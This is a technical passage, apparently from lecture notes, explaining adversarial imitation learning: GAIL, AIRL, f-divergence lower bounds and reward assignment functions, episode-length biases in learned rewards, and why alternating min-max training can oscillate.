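At each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so the best discriminator is D* = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it back gives 2·JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − log 4, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, also derives. Up to the constant, GAIL's objective is therefore

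min_π 2·JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on entropy.

For the hesitant agent in the corridor, ρ_E/ρ_π is 1.1 on the expert's three pairs, so D* is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, on those pairs. D* is 0 on (A, wait). The agent's reward is −c = −log(1 − D), which is 0.74 for each of the expert's pairs and 0 for waiting. An agent that maximises this reward stops waiting. Its occupancy measure then equals the expert's, D* becomes ½ on every pair, and the reward for each pair is log 2, about 0.69. The next section compares other formulas for turning the same discriminator into a reward.

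### The training loop

The objective has the same form as that of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 for producing images and other data. In a GAN, one network generates samples while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. In GAIL, the agent's state-action pairs take the place of the generated samples. Training repeats four steps:

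1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator's parameters to raise the average of log D on expert pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the new agent pairs.
3. Give each agent pair the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), using the updated discriminator, and estimate Q(s,a), the discounted sum of these rewards from that pair onwards.
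4. Update the policy's parameters θ with a reinforcement-learning step in the direction of the average of ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a), plus λ times the gradient of the entropy.

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes directly back into the network that generated the image. In GAIL, an action affects later states through the environment, whose transition probabilities are unknown. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) describes the environment as a black box that prevents end-to-end differentiation. The formula in step 4 avoids this problem because it needs only the derivative of the policy's action probabilities. It makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them.

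These estimates are noisy, so Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each step. The loop never fully solves the reinforcement-learning problem for a fixed cost. But the duality result assumes exact optimisation over all policies and costs, and it relies on convexity in ρ_π, which is lost once neural networks represent the policy and discriminator. Such alternating updates can oscillate, as a later section explains.

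### What the experiments found

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the MuJoCo physics simulator and ranged from a two-jointed reaching arm to a humanoid with 376 observation dimensions. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true costs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and the two feature-based methods, in their large-scale versions from *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. The datasets contained 1 to 10 trajectories for the classic tasks, 4 to 25 for most of the others and 80 to 240 for the humanoid.

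The table gives average scores on the MuJoCo tasks with the smallest datasets. Higher is better.

| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
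| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL reached at least 0.7 in almost every setting. It matched the expert on Humanoid at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning stayed below 0.6 even with 240 trajectories. Feature matching scored about half as much as the expert on Humanoid. Tripling the demonstrations barely changed its score, which suggests that its fixed features were the main limit.

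The arm task, Reacher, was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, while cloning came close to the expert. An entropy weight (λ) of 0.001 improved GAIL's score from −67 to −32. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero for all the other tasks, so the entropy term that began the derivation did not affect most of the results.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, the agent trained for 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs, to imitate about 4,000 pairs from the expert. Ho and Ermon say this amount of interaction is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost. They expected learning to be faster if the agent started from a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

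The poor results for cloning depend partly on how Ho and Ermon prepared the demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, point out that the recorded state-action pairs were not consecutive, so the data omitted many states that the expert visited. Given one complete trajectory, and a penalty on large network weights to limit overfitting, cloning nearly matched the expert on the MuJoCo tasks they tried. Transitions in these tasks are almost deterministic and the starting states vary little, so an agent that copies a complete trajectory can stay close to it. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) had found that cloning usually failed with one trajectory and succeeded with ten. Li and colleagues attribute the one-trajectory failures to overfitting.

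GAIL's advantage in these experiments was therefore its ability to learn from scattered state-action pairs. It learns how to get from one demonstrated state to another by interacting with the environment, while cloning has to guess. The experiments provide less evidence about environments with random transitions or widely varying starting states.

Matching a single occupancy measure can also fail to distinguish between different experts. In an InfoGAIL experiment with demonstrations of three kinds of circular path on a plane, GAIL learned to move in circles but did not separate the three kinds. InfoGAIL separated them by adding an input that selects a style and rewarding the agent for making that style recognisable.

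### A discriminator that contains the policy

GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. The ideal discriminator's logit is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which compares the expert with the current agent. It is zero everywhere once the two match, whatever the expert's reward was.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a discriminator with a particular structure does contain a reward. A standard discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q), where p(τ) is the expert's probability of a trajectory and q(τ) is the agent's. But the agent's action probabilities are already known. Finn and colleagues therefore used the known q and modelled p as the maximum-entropy distribution for a learned return R(τ):

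D(τ) = (e^{R(τ)}/Z) / (e^{R(τ)}/Z + q(τ))

Here Z is one extra trainable number. Setting the derivative of the classification loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[ e^{R(τ)} / (½ e^{R(τ)}/Z + ½ q(τ)) ],

where μ is an equal mixture of demonstrations and agent trajectories. This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function that guided cost learning uses, with the current model supplying the unknown probability of each demonstration. At this value of Z, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy loss, estimated from the same samples. The agent's reward is the logit, R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Since log Z is constant for the agent, maximising the expected logit means maximising return plus entropy, which is how guided cost learning trains its sampler. The two methods are therefore the same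 algorithm.

The equivalence extends to energy-based models in general, which give each object x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to e^{−E(x)}. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which x is a trajectory and its energy is minus the return. The same discriminator could therefore train an energy-based model of images or text, if the generator can compute the probability of its own samples.

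The 2016 paper was purely theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine implemented the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and it worked only on a pendulum, the simplest of four tasks. On Ant, with 50 demonstrations, it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. They found that a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the agent a poor training signal.

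### AIRL and the reward it recovers

Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies the same structure to single steps:

D(s,a) = e^{f(s,a)} / (e^{f(s,a)} + π(a|s))

The logit is f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the agent again maximises a learned reward f plus entropy. If the agent matches the expert, D is ½ and f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). This equals the expert's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), by the soft Bellman equations. The advantage measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. Kang points out that it contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, which behavioural cloning also estimates.

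An agent can imitate by maximising the advantage, but the result may not transfer to a changed environment. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Returning from A to S earns +1, and returning from B earns −1. A reward that pays +1 for action a and −1 for action b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with the true reward switches to b, while an agent with the substitute reward keeps choosing a and landing in B.

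To separate the reward from this kind of shaping, AIRL splits f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h has the form of the potential Φ from the first section, and g is the reward to keep. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g = r and h = V is one solution. To find out whether it is the only one, let Δ = h − V. Subtracting the two expressions gives, for every transition that can occur,

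g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.

If s can lead to either x or y, then Δ(x) = Δ(y). Fu and colleagues call x and y linked, and they require chains of links to connect all states, a condition they call decomposability. Under this condition, Δ is a constant k and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k, so AIRL has recovered the true reward up to a constant.

The corridor meets this condition if the expert sometimes waits. Cell A can lead to A or B, and B can lead to B or C, so all three cells are linked. If the robot can only go forward, each cell has one successor and no cells are linked. Setting g and h to zero then fits perfectly, so a zero reward again explains all of the expert's behavior.

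Kang shows that each assumption matters:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** If g can also depend on the action, any choice of h fits with a suitable g.
- **Transitions are deterministic.** Otherwise h(s′) varies with the random next state, while the advantage does not. Replacing h(s′) with its expected value removes this mismatch, but a unique answer then requires a stronger condition on the transitions.
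- **The states are linked.** If they form separate groups, each group can have its own constant.
- **Training reaches the exact saddle point.** Before that, f also reflects how the current agent differs from the expert.

A later section covers the general conditions for identifying a reward.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in a random 16-state environment. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it remained optimal after they changed the transitions. With an action-dependent g, the agent did only slightly better than chance after the change. They also learned a reward from a four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new agent trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact robot.

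On imitation tasks without transfer, AIRL with an action-dependent g performed about as well as GAIL. The state-only version scored 892 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,840 for the action-dependent version, probably because the true reward for that task penalizes large actions.

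## The variational lower bound and the reward it gives the agent

GAIL's link between a classifier, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the agent's reward is a special case of a formula that covers a family of divergences.

### f-divergences and their lower bound

An f-divergence compares two distributions P and Q through their density ratio p/q:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ_x q(x) f( p(x)/q(x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Convexity ensures that D_f is never negative. In this section P is the expert's ρ_E and Q is the agent's ρ_π. The choice f(u) = u log u gives KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), the forward KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E).

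This definition needs the density ratio at every state-action pair, but in practice only samples are available. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan published a way around this in 2010, and Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, applied it to imitation. It uses the convex conjugate f* from the previous section. Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function, so f(u) = max_t [ tu − f*(t) ], and therefore

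D_f(P‖Q) = Σ_x q(x) max_t [ t p(x)/q(x) − f*(t) ].

The maximum picks the best t separately for each x. If some function T(x) supplies the values of t instead, no term can get larger, so

D_f(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)].

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound, and T is its test function. We can estimate both averages from samples. Setting the derivative of tu − f*(t) with respect to t to zero gives t = f′(u), so the best test function is T = f′(p/q), which makes the two sides equal.

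Suppose that at a junction the expert turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the agent turns each way half the time. The forward KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368. For this divergence, f*(t) = e^(t−1) and the best T is 1 + log(p/q). The expert's average of T is 1.368, and the agent's average of e^(T−1) is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. The bound is the difference between these averages, 0.368, which equals the divergence.

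### From the bound to a reward

Imitation now becomes a min-max problem:

min_π max_T { E_{ρ_E}[T] − E_{ρ_π}[f*(T)] }

The agent influences only the last term, so it minimises the objective by maximising the average of f*(T) over the state-action pairs it visits. This makes f*(T(s,a)) the agent's reward, as Zhang and Stadie (2022) explain in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*. When T is optimal, the reward equals u f′(u) − f(u), where u = ρ_E/ρ_π. Its derivative with respect to u is u f″(u), which is never negative for a convex f, so the reward for a pair never falls as the expert visits it more often relative to the agent.

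One classifier can replace the separate T that each divergence would otherwise need. An ideal classifier's logit ℓ equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so a formula called the reward assignment function can turn the logit directly into a reward. The table omits additive constants from the rewards.

| Divergence | f(u) | Lower bound | Reward | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | E_E[T] − E_π[e^(T−1)] | e^ℓ | KL-VIM |
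| Reverse KL | −log u | E_E[T] + E_π[1 + log(−T)] | ℓ | AIRL |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | E_E[T] + E_π[log(2 − e^T)] | log(1 + e^ℓ) | GAIL |
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | E_E[T] − E_π[T], with \|T\| ≤ ½ | ½ sign(ℓ) | TV-VIM |

The two VIM methods are versions of Ke and colleagues' variational imitation framework (f-VIM). In the Jensen–Shannon row, the best T is log(2D). Substituting it gives GAIL's classification objective plus log 4, and the agent's reward becomes −log(1 − D) − log 2.

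*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses the reverse KL row to explain AIRL. The best T is −ρ_π/ρ_E, which gives a reward of ℓ − 1, while AIRL's reward is ℓ. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also describes AIRL as minimising the reverse KL divergence, but states that its reward differs subtly from the adversarial one.

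The same construction fits into Ho and Ermon's framework. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the regulariser ψ(c) = Σ ρ_E [f*(c) − c] turns the framework's objective into an f-divergence minus an entropy bonus. Setting f*(c) = −log(1 − e^c) gives GAIL's regulariser.

### Forward KL and FAIRL

With the best T, the forward KL reward is ρ_E/ρ_π, and its average under ρ_π is 1 for every policy that covers the expert. The reward can still train the agent because policy-gradient methods hold rewards fixed during an update. At the junction, the average is 1, but a left turn earns 1.8 and a right turn 0.2, so the agent learns to turn left more often, as the expert does. Ghasemipour and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in concluding that this reward gives the agent no training signal.

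Their alternative, FAIRL, keeps AIRL's classifier but changes the reward to −ℓe^ℓ. The average reward is then exactly minus the forward KL divergence:

Σ ρ_π (ρ_E/ρ_π) log(ρ_π/ρ_E) = −KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π).

However, this reward does not come from the lower bound. It rises with ℓ until ℓ = −1 and then falls, whereas the bound's rewards never fall. At the junction, a left turn has a reward of −1.06 and a right turn has a reward of 0.32. An agent trained with these rewards held fixed will turn right more often and move away from the expert's behavior. The average reward has the correct value for the current policy, but the policy gradient does not account for how the rewards change with the policy.

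Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the shape differently. They expect the agent to spread over low-probability regions and then move gradually inwards to the expert's most common behaviour.

The table compares reward assignment functions at three values of the logit. Its last row is log D, which Ghasemipour and colleagues give as GAIL's reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) calls it GAIL-heuristic.

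| Reward | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL from the bound, e^ℓ | 0.14 | 1 | 7.39 | Always positive |
| FAIRL, −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 | Either |
| AIRL, ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 | Either |
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 | Always positive |
| GAIL-heuristic, log D | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | Always negative |

Experiments with FAIRL have produced conflicting results. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested it on four MuJoCo tasks, clipping the logits to between −10 and 10 and tuning the reward scale and gradient penalty for each task and dataset size. With four demonstrations on Ant, FAIRL scored 6,607, AIRL 6,024 and behavioural cloning 82. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL performed poorly both on MuJoCo tasks and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, which they attribute to its steep penalties at positive logits. Another factor may be that, in their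 analysis of GAIL and a newer method, many of the visited pairs had log ratios between −1 and 0, where FAIRL's reward falls as behaviour becomes more expert-like.

### When the choice of divergence matters

If the agent can match the expert exactly, every divergence in the table has the same solution, ρ_π = ρ_E. The choice of divergence matters when no available policy matches the expert. For example, an expert might steer sometimes left and sometimes right around a tree. If the agent's policy is a single Gaussian over steering angles, averaging the two directions would steer it into the tree.

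Ke and colleagues reduced this problem to one state with three actions. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The agent can always choose a, always choose b, or use a mixed policy that chooses a and b 28% of the time each and c the remaining 44%. The divergences are:

| Agent's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a (or always b) | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.216 |
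| Mixed | 0.580 | ∞ | 0.184 |

The mixed policy scores better under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, even though nearly half the time it takes action c, which the expert never takes. Under reverse KL, copying one of the expert's two habits scores better. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre cell and expert routes on both sides of it. Under Jensen–Shannon, always choosing a would score better if the mixed policy chose c often enough.

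Reverse KL is therefore the safer choice when any one of the expert's habits is enough, but a poor choice when the agent needs to reproduce all of them. Once the agent has learned one habit, it has little incentive to learn the rest.

The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with GAIL on six MuJoCo tasks. Reverse KL scored higher on three and similarly on the other three, but the experts in these tasks had only one style of behaviour. Training also tended to get stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed some of the true reward into the agent's reward, with a weight of 0.2.

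Ghasemipour and colleagues asked whether adversarial methods beat cloning because of the direction of the KL divergence. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence over actions alone. AIRL and FAIRL performed about equally well, and both did far better than cloning. The researchers concluded that adversarial methods do better mainly because they match the states the expert visits. This argument assumes that FAIRL minimises the forward KL divergence, which the junction example gives reason to doubt.

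### How the bound and the divergence come apart

The bound D_f ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] holds for any test function T, but it can be loose when the discriminator is too small or too heavily regularised to represent the best T. Suppose the discriminator at the junction learns only half the log ratio, so T = 1 + ½ log(p/q). The expert's average of T is then 1.184, the agent's average of e^(T−1) is 0.894, and the bound is 0.290 instead of 0.368. Ke and colleagues warn that reverse KL is especially demanding because its best T, −ρ_π/ρ_E, has no lower limit. For a pair that the agent visits 1,000 times as often as the expert, T should be −1,000.

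With finite samples, the divergence estimate can be too high or too low. In a continuous environment, no two samples coincide, so a flexible discriminator can memorise which ones came from the expert. The estimated divergence can then be large even when the two distributions are identical. The inequality holds for exact expectations, but it need not hold for averages over the samples used to train the discriminator.

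Estimates can also be too low. Ke and colleagues compared estimated and exact divergences in their small environments. Among the 1% of policies with the lowest estimates, the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon estimates were often well below the true values. They suspect the samples missed places the expert visits and the agent does not. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate also tends to select underestimates.

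The remaining gap arises because the agent changes while the discriminator stays the same. Suppose T is perfect for the initial agent, which splits 50–50 at the junction, and the agent then updates several times against fixed rewards from T.

| Agent's left and right probabilities | True forward KL | Bound with the old T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | −0.272 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.144 | −0.416 |
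| 1, 0 | ∞ | −0.432 |

The agent matches the expert in the second row, but the old rewards are still higher for turning left, so it keeps shifting toward left turns. The bound falls at every step and reaches its minimum when the agent always turns left. By then the true divergence is infinite, because the agent no longer covers the expert's right turns.

When the policy is trained to minimise a lower bound, the loss can fall while the divergence rises, whereas reducing an upper bound would limit the divergence. However, the gradient of the lower bound equals the gradient of the true divergence at the policy for which T is optimal. Small policy steps and frequent discriminator updates therefore help keep the rewards useful.

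Another gap exists before any sampling. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between occupancy measures is a lower bound on the divergence between trajectory distributions, because occupancy measures discard the order of events. If the expert can answer questions during training, reverse KL avoids this gap. The trajectory divergence then equals the episode length times the average divergence between the agent's and the expert's action distributions in the states the agent visits. The agent no longer has to estimate how often the expert visits each state, but it needs expert actions for the states it visits itself.

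### How large a divergence can samples certify?

Some problems with finite samples remain however good the discriminator is. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that take N independent samples from q and report a lower bound on KL(p‖q). If such a method must be right with high probability for every pair of distributions, it cannot reliably report more than ln N, even with complete knowledge of p.

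Their proof mixes a little of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. But N samples from q̃ all come from the q part with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least one quarter for N ≥ 2, and they then have the same distribution as samples from q. So a method that often reported more than ln N for q would also do so too often for q̃, where it would be wrong.

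In imitation, both distributions are usually known only from samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same log N limit for that case. Two hundred independent pairs from each distribution could be used to certify a KL divergence of at most 5.3, and 50,000 pairs a divergence of at most 10.8. Certifying a divergence of 20 would take about 485 million pairs. Successive pairs from one trajectory are not independent, so demonstrations may contain less information than the number of pairs suggests.

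The exponential term in the forward KL bound shows how this limit appears in practice. Suppose the expert takes some action 10% of the time and the agent takes it 0.01% of the time. The true divergence is 0.596. At the best T, e^(T−1) is 1,000 for this action, so it should contribute 0.1 to the agent's average. In a batch of 1,000 agent samples:

- With probability 90%, the action is absent and the estimated bound is about 0.70.
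- With probability 9%, it appears once and the estimate is about −0.30.

This happens even with a perfect T and an exact average for the expert. McAllester and Stratos describe the same problem in a related KL bound that takes the logarithm of an average exponential, where rare events that never appear in the samples can dominate the average. Their theorem covers any estimator, so the limit also applies to formulas without an exponential.

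The result is about certifying that a divergence is large without assumptions about the distributions. It doesn't prevent an agent from reducing a divergence, and Ke and colleagues point out that imitation only requires minimising the divergence, not measuring it. But a low estimate is weak evidence that the agent has matched the expert.

### Moving the exponential out of the reward

Large values of T cause more trouble in imitation than in image generation. Ke and colleagues took their formulas for T from f-GAN, which extended GANs to other f-divergences. For forward KL, T is the network's output v, so the agent's reward is e^(v−1). An output of 10 gives a reward of about 8,100. Policy-gradient updates grow in proportion to the rewards, so a reward this large can ruin an update.

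Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, changed the order of the design. They choose a well-behaved reward r(v) first and then set

T = (f*)⁻¹( r(v) ).

Since f*(T) = r(v), the objective becomes

min_π max_v { E_{ρ_E}[ (f*)⁻¹(r(v)) ] − E_{ρ_π}[ r(v) ] }.

Arumugam and colleagues use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), for r, which keeps rewards between 0 and 1. For forward KL, the expert's term is then 1 + log r(v). Any extreme values now affect the discriminator instead of the agent, and the researchers expected the discriminator to handle them better because it trains by backpropagation.

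This stability comes with a looser bound. The ideal forward KL reward is ρ_E/ρ_π, which is 1.8 for a left turn at the junction, but a sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so the best bound is 0.239 instead of 0.368. The best bound still reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the agent's target has not changed, but the objective now measures the distance to it differently.

Arumugam and colleagues compared four divergences on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, using 20 demonstrations and ten random seeds. With the original formulas, exploding gradients crashed every run that used forward or reverse KL. Limiting the size of the gradients let some runs finish, but forward KL still did worse than the version with sigmoid rewards, and reverse KL failed to learn a useful policy. With sigmoid rewards, all four divergences produced nearly optimal agents on all four tasks.

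The success of forward KL contradicts the claim that it gives no training signal. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that forward KL works because their discriminator is never optimal, but in the junction example even an optimal discriminator gives a signal. Their result, which doesn't rely on FAIRL, also supports Ghasemipour and colleagues' view that the direction of the KL divergence matters little on these tasks.

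They also tested imitation from observation, where demonstrations record states but not actions, and the discriminator compares pairs of successive states. The choice of divergence mattered more here, but no divergence was best on every task. Forward KL and total variation did well on Hopper, reverse KL on HalfCheetah, and total variation and the GAN objective on Walker. These gains depended on a gradient penalty for the discriminator. On Ant, which has 111 observation dimensions, every version performed far worse than the expert, and the penalty made learning worse.

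### Rewards that change the length of an episode

The reward tables omit additive constants, which is harmless if, as Ghasemipour and colleagues assume, all episodes have the same length or the probability of ending is the same at every step. In many tasks, however, the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends. The agent's return is then its average reward times the expected discounted length of the episode, so it can increase its return by changing the length instead of imitating the expert.

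An always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Suppose the corridor episode ends when the robot reaches the charger, and the discount factor is 0.9. With GAIL's reward and D = ½ on the expert's two moves, going straight to the charger earns 0.69 + 0.62 = 1.32. If the discriminator assigns waiting in A a 13% chance of being the expert's behaviour, each wait earns 0.14 and waiting forever earns 1.39, so the robot does better by never reaching the charger. An ideal discriminator would give waiting no reward, but a real one makes small errors that produce some reward, and the agent can collect it at every step.

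An always-negative reward instead encourages the agent to end the episode early. Suppose a walking robot's episode ends if it falls, the reward is log D, and the discount factor is 0.9. If D = ½ at every step, walking like the expert forever earns −6.93. Falling immediately earns more, −4.61, even when the discriminator is 99% sure that the fall is not the expert's behaviour.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but with an ideal discriminator its average under ρ_π is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), which is never positive. Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL and GAIL-heuristic performed poorly on MinAtar, where episode lengths vary, and suggested that mostly negative rewards had encouraged the agents to end games early. On MuJoCo tasks with a fixed length of 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. These results fit their explanation, although the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

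Fixing the length of every episode removes the incentive, but it isn't always practical. Chirra and colleagues left MinAtar's episode lengths variable because fixing them made performance much worse.

Another remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. Chirra and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with proposing absorbing states to make adversarial imitation depend less on the structure of the task. The method also adds this state to the end of the expert's completed episodes, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. If that reward is r_abs, the discounted rewards after the last real step sum to γ r_abs/(1 − γ) instead of zero.

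Every episode now continues forever, so adding a constant k to all rewards adds k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. In the corridor, the expert spends 81% of its discounted time in the absorbing state. If D = ½ there too, going straight to the charger earns 6.93, compared with 1.39 for waiting. The walking expert never falls, so its demonstrations never enter the absorbing state. If the discriminator gives that state D = 0.01, an immediate fall now earns −46, compared with −6.93 for walking.

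## Why alternating min-max training can fail to settle

The choice of divergence and reward determines where the minimum of the objective lies, but does not guarantee that training reaches it. Ho and Ermon's saddle point relies on an objective that is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost. In practice, training searches over network parameters, and the objective may not be convex or concave in those.

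For example, suppose a robot earns 1 if its first two actions are both "forward", and a single parameter p sets its probability of going forward at each step. Its expected reward is p². Averaging the occupancy measures for "always forward" and "always wait" gives an expected reward of ½, but averaging their parameters gives p = ½ and an expected reward of only ¼. The expected cost, −p², is concave in p, but minimisation needs a convex function. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) names this missing convex-concave structure as one of three main obstacles to a theory of GAIL. Without it, training can stop at a suboptimal point, and a saddle point may not exist.

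Restoring convexity would not be enough, because gradient steps can fail to settle even in a convex-concave game.

### A game that goes in circles

In the game xy, one player chooses x to make the product small and the other chooses y to make it large. Here x stands for the agent and y for the discriminator. The only saddle point is x = y = 0. With infinitely small gradient steps, the players move according to

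dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the solution forever.

A simultaneous step of size h changes x to x − hy and y to y + hx. This multiplies the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², by 1 + h². At h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.64. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. At h = 0.01, covering the same training time takes 1,000 steps, which multiply the distance by 1.05.

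GAIL's players take turns instead. In this game, alternating steps of 0.1 keep them on a closed loop, and their distance from the equilibrium varies by about 5% without growing or shrinking over time.

The eigenvalues of the update explain these results. Near a solution, one round of training approximately multiplies the parameters' offset from that solution by a matrix, and training converges if every eigenvalue of the matrix has an absolute value below 1. For simultaneous steps of size h, the eigenvalues are 1 + hμ, where the μ are the eigenvalues of the continuous system. Here μ = ±i, which is pure rotation, and h = 0.1, so the update's eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.1i. Their absolute value is about 1.005, so training moves slowly away from the solution.

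The game converges only if μ has a negative real part, which acts as damping. Subtracting a penalty of 0.15y² from the discriminator's objective changes μ to −0.15 ± 0.99i. The table shows four versions of the game, all starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with steps of 0.1.

| Update | Average factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1.000 | about 1 |
| Simultaneous | 1.005 | 1.64 |
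| Simultaneous, but x responds to a y that is one step older | 1.010 | about 2.7 |
| Simultaneous, with the penalty on y | 0.990 | about 0.4 |

### The same rotation in a GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) demonstrates this rotation in a very small GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator scores a point by multiplying it by ψ. In imitation terms, the expert always steers at angle 0 and the agent always steers at angle θ. With the standard GAN loss, the objective near the solution is ½θψ plus a constant, which is the game xy scaled by ½.

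While θ is positive, the discriminator's slope ψ grows steeper and pushes the agent towards 0. The slope is steepest when the agent reaches 0, so the agent overshoots. The slope then has to reverse to push the agent back, and the agent overshoots again from the other side. Even if the agent starts at 0, nothing flattens the slope, because the two sets of samples coincide and every slope classifies them equally well.

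Mescheder and colleagues proved that with infinitely small steps, the parameters circle the solution. They also proved that when the generator and discriminator are updated simultaneously, the parameters never get closer to the solution, whatever the step size. In their experiments, updating the two in turn led to stable cycles, and taking extra discriminator steps per generator step did not help.

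Earlier work proved that GANs converge locally if the real and generated data both have smooth densities over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues showed that convergence can fail when the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, such as a surface. This matters for imitation because a deterministic expert's action is a function of the state, so its state-action pairs lie on a surface. GAIL doesn't match this case exactly, because an agent with a Gaussian policy spreads its actions around that surface. Some gradient penalties restore local convergence, and a later section covers their use.

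Training that converges in theory can still look like endless oscillation. The proofs in the supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* show that simultaneous steps converge for eigenvalues μ = −a ± bi only if

h < 2a/(a² + b²).

With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the step size must be below 0.02. Even at the best step size, it takes about 14,000 steps to halve the distance.

### What sequential control adds

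The agent faces further difficulties that an image generator does not. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, point out that each discriminator update changes the agent's objective. So a proof that a reinforcement-learning method converges for a fixed reward does not carry over to GAIL.

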